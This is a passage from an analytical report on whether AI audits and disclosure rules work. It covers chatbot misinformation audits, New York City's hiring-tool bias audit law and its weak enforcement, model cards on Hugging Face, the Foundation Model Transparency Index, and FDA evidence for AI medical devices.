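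In 2024, however, the chatbots had declined to answer 31% of the questions, often because the events were too recent for them. A year later many could search the web, and they declined none. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than when refusals are included. The share of all questions on which they correctly rejected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots became safer depends on whether a user is better off with no answer or with one that is wrong about a third of the time. For a question about a medicine or an election, no answer seems preferable.

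NewsGuard also changed the false claims every month to keep up with the news, so some of the difference may come from harder questions. For most of that first year, it published only the combined result, without each chatbot's score. Raji and Buolamwini would not have expected this to push companies to improve, because a combined result doesn't embarrass any particular company.

In February 2025 the BBC reported that its journalists had found significant problems in 51% of the answers about the news that it had collected from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It repeated the exercise later that year with other public broadcasters, and in October they reported 45%. The second round covered many more countries and languages, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, and the six-point fall could easily come from the change in questions or graders.

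Even perfectly matched tests before and after an audit would leave the cause of any improvement uncertain. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ each released a new version of a narrow product, and two of them said why. Chatbot developers replace the whole model several times a year and change thousands of behaviours at once, so a better score may have nothing to do with the audit. To help identify the cause, an auditor could keep half of the questions secret and publish the other half with each company's results. If a company then improved only on the published half, it would have fixed its answers to those questions rather than the underlying problem. If it improved equally on both halves, but not on a similar set of questions about an unpublicised topic, there would be good reason to credit the audit.

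## Laws that require audits and disclosure

Buolamwini and Gebru could choose which companies to test, but they could not require the rest of the industry to be tested, as a law can. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI, through Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. Employers must publish a summary of each audit, so outsiders can judge what the law has produced.

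### What New York's hiring law requires

An employer that uses one of these tools has three duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026):

- It must hire an independent auditor every year to check how the tool treats applicants of each sex and race.
- It must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- It must tell candidates in New York that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to ask for a different process.

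The employer does not have to grant that last request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer can therefore avoid the law by deciding that its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview, even though another company using the same software might have to get it audited.

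### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The audit's main result is an impact ratio for each group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants, where the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

That is exactly the threshold American regulators use. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method has an "adverse impact" on a group. It is only a rule of thumb, so the ratio alone can't establish whether a method is discriminatory.

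Local Law 144 requires audits to report the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency enforces the city's own discrimination law. Illinois is stricter. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

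Even with a pass mark of 0.8, the ratio can miss a large disparity or, when a group is small, flag a fair tool. If a tool advances 99% of white applicants and 90% of black applicants, the ratio is 0.91, although the tool rejects black applicants ten times as often as white applicants. If a fair tool advances half of all applicants, the ratio for a group of 20 will fall below 0.8 about 13% of the time by chance.

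The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This removes some noise, but also many of the results for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason.

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. Auditors of these tools count how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's in the audit is then 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, and the actual ratio is 0.43.

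### How many employers have published an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students spend up to 30 minutes per employer looking for the required documents, as job-seekers would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

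These figures don't show that more than nine in ten employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be waiting for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. Or it may be in breach, either because it has never heard of the law or because it is hiding the result of an audit it commissioned.

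Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count only the employers that comply, because they have no way of knowing which others the law covers. When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another company published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports were. A job applicant in New York has to search the footer of a careers page for a table of ratios with little explanation, whereas a diner in Los Angeles sees a restaurant's hygiene grade on the way in. Even an applicant who understands the table doesn't know whether human recruiters would be fairer, because nobody has to audit them.

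Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications. But much of that software may fall outside the law, so these figures don't show what share of companies broke it either.

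The city could have made the search much easier by keeping a public collection of the audits, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of none. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared.

### What the published audits contain

Most of the published impact ratios look good. Wright and colleagues analysed 13 different reports and found that only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their 116 audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit can report dozens of ratios. At the rate Wright and colleagues found, a report with 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio about half the time. All the low ratios in Gerchick and colleagues' study came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

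The good ratios are less reassuring than they look because many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors must leave them out of the calculation. Auditors must also report how many people they left out. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose n members of a group are known to have applied and the tool selected s of them, while x applicants belong to no recorded group. If all x belong to this group, then

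s/(n + x) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unrecorded applicants, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. An example with two groups shows how much the result can vary.

| | First group | Second group | Second group's impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded applicants only | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
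| 30 more in the second group, all rejected | 50 of 100 | 45 of 130 | 0.69 |
| 30 more in the second group, all selected | 50 of 100 | 75 of 130 | 1.00 (now the most-selected group) |

The auditor would report 0.90 in all three cases. As few as 13 unrecorded rejections in the second group would bring the true ratio below 0.8.

In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the least favourable assumption. That assumption is deliberately extreme, since the unrecorded applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed they were spread across groups in the same proportions as the recorded applicants, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. These figures show that a reader often cannot tell from the published ratio whether a tool's actual ratio is below 0.8, but they do not estimate how many tools discriminate.

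Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not test the hiring tool. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same product. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports shared results that probably came from the same analyses. This may be legal, but employers set different cut-offs, so a JetBlue applicant can't learn from pooled figures how the tool treats the company's applicants.

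Some companies nevertheless advertised their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. The law sets no pass mark, so auditors can set their own. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including in cases where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. This is close to the audit washing that Ojewale and colleagues warned about.

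Annual audits should at least show whether a tool is getting better, but Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of those successors covered the same data period as the earlier report, while others added newer records. The reports also lacked version numbers, so a change in the ratio might reflect a new product, a different mix of jobs or different data. The repeat test of Gender Shades was much more informative because Raji and Buolamwini tested each company's current product on the same photographs.

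### Why an employer might hide a bad result

An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that it is safer to publish nothing and risk a city fine. They put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, so a suit by the federal government is now less likely, but applicants can still sue.

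Some evidence suggests that employers act on this incentive. In a companion study by Lara Groves and others, several audit firms told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below four-fifths for some group. If so, the published audits overstate how well these tools typically do. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had removed an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They could not establish why, and the company may have stopped using the tool in New York.

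One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. This is a documented change in hiring, and it means fewer applicants face a possibly faulty tool. Those applicants may not be better off, because the human recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software. The company also kept using the tools elsewhere, so the vendor had little reason to fix them.

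Audits under Local Law 144 would miss some discrimination even if every employer published one, because they measure only sex and race. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal suit over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit of that software might have shown no disparity by sex or race.

### How the city has enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. Mayuga (2025), then its commissioner, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources when the law passed. Mayuga described the department's approach as "education-first" and said it had not had many complaints.

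In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff went through the same companies' audits and identified at least 17 possible breaches. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which performs Local Law 144 audits itself.)

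The 17 possible breaches are unconfirmed, and they can't be used to estimate a rate for New York employers in general. The department took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The check therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply, not those that had published nothing.

The low number of complaints is equally hard to interpret. The department received only two about hiring tools in the period the Comptroller reviewed, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never reached the department, as DLA Piper notes. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a hiring tool if they do not know that software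 rejected them, so a system that relies on complaints suits these tools badly.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to look for offenders on its own initiative, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it did have that power and rarely used it.

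The department has since become more aggressive. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over around the start of 2026 with a larger budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised clients in November 2026 to expect tougher investigations and to list the hiring tools they use. But most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and chatbots, and no fine under Local Law 144 is publicly known. The Comptroller's staff described enforcement actions up to mid-2025 as rare, with no follow-up to check that employers had fixed the problem. A bill before the council would create a city office to take complaints about AI.

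### Platform audits, impact assessments and public registers

Other governments have given companies and agencies less freedom to decide whether a rule applies to them, or have asked for a description of the system instead of a test. The table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | Who it covers | What becomes public | What follows from a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies whose tools meet the definition | Selection rates and impact ratios | Nothing under this law |
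| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Risk assessment, audit report and the company's response | The company must make changes or explain why not, and regulators can fine it |
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions about people or businesses | Answers to a questionnaire and a risk level | A higher level brings stricter safeguards |
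| British algorithm register | Central government departments, mainly | A description of each tool | No automatic consequence |
| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies, at first on a voluntary basis | A description of each algorithm | No automatic consequence |

The European scheme has the clearest coverage because the European Commission decides which services are large enough to be included, though companies can challenge the decision in court. Each company must assess the risks of its service every year, including those from its recommendation algorithms, and pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to set out what it will change or why it won't.

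The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Their quality is harder to judge than a bias audit's because the legal duties are broad. A platform must reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to children's health, but the law sets no numerical limit on harm. An auditor can check that the company has a reasonable process, but a good process may still produce a harmful feed. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial.

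The Act has changed products, though the best-documented change came from a regulator's action and not from an annual audit. In the spring of 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting the risk assessment that the Act requires for such a feature. The Commission opened proceedings in April, TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August the company made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. Because the missing assessment was easy to prove, the Commission could act before anyone had measured how addictive the rewards were. Without that measurement, the case doesn't show how many users the withdrawal protected.

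Canada's scheme ties the paperwork more directly to a consequence. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire before they automate a decision such as who gets a permit or a benefit. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, and at the two highest, a human must make the final decision.

The department fills in the questionnaire itself, however, and its answers can lower the level. A system that scores 55% of the possible risk points is at Level III. If the department reports at least 80% of the available safeguards, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the risk score, which brings the system down to Level II, where software may decide alone. The deduction rewards good safeguards, but it also gives departments a reason to overstate them.

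Coverage has also been thin in Canada. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a list of 303 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tried. At the time, the federal government had published fewer than 30 impact assessments. Many of the 303 tools belonged to provinces, cities or police forces, or predated the rule, so most of the difference may be lawful. Even so, the published assessments covered only a small part of what governments were doing.

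How complete the British and Dutch registers are depends on whether departments file records. Britain made its register compulsory for central departments in February 2024, and a year later Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that it held only 33 records. The Dutch register is much larger, with more than a thousand algorithms by 2025. But the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations in 2024 and found that only 5% of their 433 AI systems were in the register, and that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Many of the register's entries are for simple rule-based algorithms, so its size is a poor measure of how completely it covers AI.

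New York City also publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. This list too relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson answered the state's criticism by noting that the latest list contained a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting, or that the agencies had bought more software.

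Even when a register changes nothing directly, it can help journalists and lawyers investigate tools they would otherwise not know about. Each entry gives them a name, a purpose and a department to question. But the system's owner writes the description and usually leaves out error rates by group, so even an accurate entry may not show that a tool makes terrible decisions.

### Whether hiring has become fairer

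Neither Gerchick and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues measured whether New York's law had made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the published audits. The audits cover an unknown share of the tools in use, employers with bad results have reason to withhold them, and there are no comparable figures from before the law.

They still see some value in the law, which has created work for auditors and made at least some employers ask what their software does and whether they need it. These benefits are real, but they come early in the process that is supposed to lead to safer systems. An employer can still read a poor audit, file it and change nothing.

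New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a further study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. This may help, but a study confined to employees would miss the applicants whom hiring software rejects.

A better study would use the vendors' records. A company that sells the same hiring tool in New York and Chicago could compare how often the tool advanced each group in both cities, before and after July 2023. If the gap between groups narrowed in New York and stayed the same in Chicago, the law was probably part of the reason. The researchers would also have to include employers that stopped using the tool, and find out whom their recruiters chose without it.

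Equal selection rates would not show whether the software made fewer mistakes, since choosing applicants by lottery would also produce equal rates. To measure mistakes, the researchers would need data on how well the people it advanced did in the job and, ideally, on how well a few applicants it rejected did after employers hired them anyway. Local Law 144 does not require employers to collect any of this data.

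## What developers publish and what practitioners say

Most developers have no legal duty to document their models, so the model cards they publish show what they choose to disclose. Hugging Face is the easiest place to study this. Its public library now holds millions of models, each with a page where its developer can post a card.

### A census of model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models in the library on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used software to search for keywords marking each standard section, so they measured whether a topic appeared, not how well the developer covered it.

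| Section | Share of all cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly explained how they had built a model and left out how well it worked. They already have the training details, whereas an evaluation takes extra work and a list of limitations may put users off. Developers who included an evaluation tended to give one overall score. Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card around results for separate groups of people, so developers usually omitted the part most informative about reliability.

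The limitations sections often lacked detail too. About 30% covered the limits of the data, and 27% covered those of the model. In the 100 most popular cards, 89% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not for production use. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but users can't learn from it which inputs the model gets wrong.

Few developers wrote the environmental sections themselves. Of the 639 sections, 542 came from software that fills in part of a model's card while training the model. Training and environmental sections became more common over the period, while the other sections became rarer.

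### What happened when researchers added cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card affects how much people use a model. From the 5,000 most downloaded models, they chose 42 that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

The team posted 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that they left alone.

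In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second batch, they rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving, on 24 November, fell within the three weeks after each batch, and downloads of the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. Two small batches with such different results are weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

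Even a clear increase in downloads would not have shown that cards make AI more reliable. The researchers changed only the descriptions, so each model made the same errors as before. A card could still prevent harm by helping people choose a model that suits their task. But good cards should then raise downloads of some models and lower those of others, because an honest account of a bad model's failures ought to discourage people from using it. Download counts also don't show who downloaded a model, what they used it for, or whether they used it at all.

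### Newer counts

Cards have become more common since the census. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models then on the site, with a median length of 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, but calls the quality of the cards highly uneven.

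Many of the models on the site are adapted versions of other people's. One IBM model had 146 descendants in the snapshot Laufer and colleagues took. As developers repeatedly adapt a model, the cards tend to get shorter and to contain more template and automatically generated text. Adapting a model can change its behaviour, so the original developer's test results may no longer apply, and a short, templated card is unlikely to include new ones.

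*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of the 100 model cards it checked. About 60% listed uses the model was not meant for, and only about 20% dealt with interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a model gives its answers. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Both samples are small, whereas the census covered every card on the site, including those for models that hardly anyone downloads. The difference between the census's 15% and the Atlas's 90% therefore doesn't show that developers in general have started to report their tests.

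Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, got much worse results from a much larger sample. For each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, they used an existing tool to turn the model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into the model. The inventories scored an average of 19.5% for model-card information, and 39% of them listed a dataset.

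The low scores partly reflect the tool, which may miss a limitation that a developer described in ordinary prose. None of the nearly 98,000 models scored above 50%, so the tool probably can't find some of the information at all. The study is a good guide to what a company could check automatically before installing a model, but it underestimates what a patient reader could learn.

Models from better-known developers are better documented. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. The average score was 64%. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, at 90%. This suggests that developers can meet most of these requirements if they plan for them from the start.

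### Cards compared with measured performance

All of these studies counted what developers had written without checking whether it was true. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) did check, using nearly 80,000 human annotations to evaluate 500 Hugging Face models for sentiment analysis, the task of classifying text as positive or negative.

About 80% of the models lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation. About 88% of authors overstated their models' performance in the model card. More popular models were not necessarily better, which is another reason not to treat downloads as a sign of quality.

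Developers can overstate their results without lying. They often test a model on data from the same source as its training data, and models tend to do worse on other data. A developer who trains twenty versions and reports the best result will also get an inflated figure. But if the errors in the cards were random, about as many authors would have understated their results as overstated them, and the 88% figure shows that the errors clearly lean toward overstatement.

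Choosing models by their cards makes this worse, because developers who report honestly are at a disadvantage if nobody checks the claims. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, but one card claims 82% and the other 95%. A buyer who trusts the cards will choose the second model and gain nothing by it, and the more candid developer will lose a customer.

The study covered one narrow task, so the 88% shouldn't be applied to medical software or chatbots. The result is still good reason to treat any unchecked performance figure as the developer's best case. Since most developers leave out limitations, a model card that lists none is almost no evidence that the model has none.

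For a task like this, a buyer can check the claim with little work. A shop that labels 400 of its own customers' messages and runs the model on them can measure an accuracy of about 80% to within four percentage points. Comparing the model's accuracy for different groups of customers would take more messages.

### Grading companies on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies instead of individual documents. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that can be used to build many different products. Researchers from Stanford and other universities assess each company's flagship model against 100 indicators, each of which earns one point or none. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that went into the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Two researchers score every indicator independently and settle their disagreements.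 The company then sees its score and can contest it or disclose more before publication.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 (often given as 40 or 41) |

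The rise in 2024 came largely from the new reporting method. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies disclosed facts that had not been public before, which added 14.2 points to the average. This was a real gain in transparency because the researchers published the companies' reports, but several companies earned some of their points easily, by clarifying that they had not used outside workers to prepare data.

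It is less clear that the 2023 grades embarrassed companies into disclosing more. The follow-up to Gender Shades found a large difference between audited and unaudited companies, but in the 2024 index the six new developers averaged 57.5, only about a point below the eight that had been graded before. The new developers could have read the first edition and prepared for the second, so this doesn't rule out an effect. But a direct request for information seems to have mattered more than a previous bad grade.

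Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average score then fell by 17 points. Most of that fall comes from a change in which companies they scored. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points.

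| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled the information from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Excluding those two companies, the average score fell by less than 2 points, although IBM and Writer made large gains and Meta and OpenAI had large losses.

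The indicators also became stricter. In 2024 a company earned a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training. A company could therefore publish the same information in both years and lose the point in 2025.

The best evidence of a real decline is specific information that companies stopped disclosing. In 2024 OpenAI named its computing provider, and AI21 Labs stated the size of its training data and the energy it had used. In 2025 they disclosed none of this. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Anyone could download Mistral's flagship model in 2024, but its 2025 flagship was closed.

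Companies were also less willing to take part in 2025. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 14 of 19 submitted reports in 2024 and 7 of 23 did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Several large companies clearly became less open, but the 17-point fall exaggerates how much the industry changed.

A high score doesn't show that a model works well. A company earns the same point for publishing poor test results as for publishing excellent ones, and disclosing water use counts as much as disclosing a risk evaluation. A low score shows that public information is missing, not that the developer has done anything wrong, as *Silent Updates* (2026) notes about its own disclosure scorecard.

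The answers to individual questions are more useful than the total for judging reliability. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a good result comes from memorised answers.

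The December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and there appears to be no 2026 edition. The next edition should be informative about training data, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of it, with penalties since August 2026, and Wan and colleagues designed their indicators to match the official template for that summary. To measure a trend, they would need to keep the same indicators, companies and reporting method for at least two consecutive editions.

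### Why developers document so little

Counting documents shows what is missing but not why. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at one large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. The practitioners also answered questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*. Two of the researchers had helped write that proposal, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

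The participants had largely improvised their existing documentation. They often found it hard to work out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know. They also didn't connect the questions they were answering with the ethical problems those questions were meant to expose. Boyd's experiment gave some evidence that datasheets help the engineers who read them, but these interviews give reason to doubt that writing one makes a dataset's creators reflect as Gebru and colleagues had hoped.

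The participants wanted documentation that fitted into their existing tools and was automated wherever possible. Gebru and colleagues had opposed such automation, and the environmental sections on Hugging Face suggest that both views are partly right. Automation produced most of the sections that existed, and it suits facts such as energy use or the number of images in a dataset. But software can't generally determine whether the people in the images agreed to their use, and filling in that answer with standard text would do more harm than leaving it blank.

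### Auditors on access and follow-up

Ojewale and colleagues surveyed audit tools and interviewed 35 people who work on AI audits. The tools didn't give these auditors enough help with finding out what harms people were suffering or with getting someone to act on the results. A better program for calculating error rates doesn't help much if the company refuses to supply the data or ignores the findings.

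Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) reached similar conclusions in *Who Audits the Auditors?* after surveying 152 people in or close to the field and interviewing 10 leading figures. Auditors described obstacles that included companies' reluctance to be audited and the lack of any power to enforce audit findings. Even a legal requirement may not solve the access problem. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for their study of New York's hiring law, and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors.

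Some outside auditors collect data from volunteers instead of asking the company for it, but this can lead to disputes. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, ended a study of Instagram that used a browser add-on to record what volunteers saw. It said that Facebook, which owned Instagram, had threatened it. Facebook said it had raised concerns about privacy and its terms of use, and denied threatening to sue. These accounts alone don't establish whether Facebook was reasonably defending users' privacy or trying to avoid scrutiny.

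Interviews are good at uncovering problems that leave no public trace. For example, researchers learned of the unpublished bias audits in New York from auditors. A small number of interviews can also be enough to find a common problem. If one team in five has a problem and researchers interview 14 people from randomly chosen teams, the chance that none of them has encountered it is about 4%.

Fourteen interviews are too few to establish how common a problem is. If 7 of the 14 practitioners report it, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%, even with a random sample. The practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study also all worked for the same company, so their answers may reflect its tools and habits.

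Practitioners' interests can also affect what they say. Auditors gain work from laws that require audits, so they have a reason to emphasise how badly companies behave without such laws. Engineers may describe what they think a responsible colleague would do rather than what they do themselves. Neither group can usually say whether an audit or datasheet reduced errors in use, because they rarely see what happens to the people a system affects.

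Audit firms could make their accounts more useful by publishing, without naming clients, how many audits they carried out in a year, how many the clients published, and how many led to a change in the product. Researchers would then have some idea of how often an audit leads to a repair.

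## Medical devices, where published evidence can be compared with later recalls

In most fields researchers can count the documents that developers publish, but they can't find out whether the documented products fail less often. American medical devices are an exception. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell them, keeps a public list of devices that use AI. It posts a summary of the evidence behind each one and also publishes records of recalls. Researchers can therefore sort devices by what their makers disclosed and check which ones the makers later recalled. (An American recall can be a correction, such as a software patch or a new warning, as well as a withdrawal from sale.)

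### What the public summaries contain

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, and it usually doesn't have to test the device on patients. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that 877 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024 had taken this route. About three-quarters were for radiology.

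The makers of 505 devices reported a clinical performance study. Another 218 devices had no such study, according to their summaries, and the summaries for the other 180 gave no information on whether one was done. Just over half of the reported studies came with no description of their design, 193 used existing records, and only 12 were randomised trials. Information on results by sex was available for 145 devices, or 16% of the full list, so readers can't compare error rates for men and women for most devices.

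Evidence that AI devices improve patients' health is much rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. For only three devices was the trial's main outcome something like death, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied on links in the FDA's own summaries, so it could have missed trials that began after clearance. The true number is probably higher, but such evidence would still be rare unless the number were many times higher.

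### Two studies of recalls

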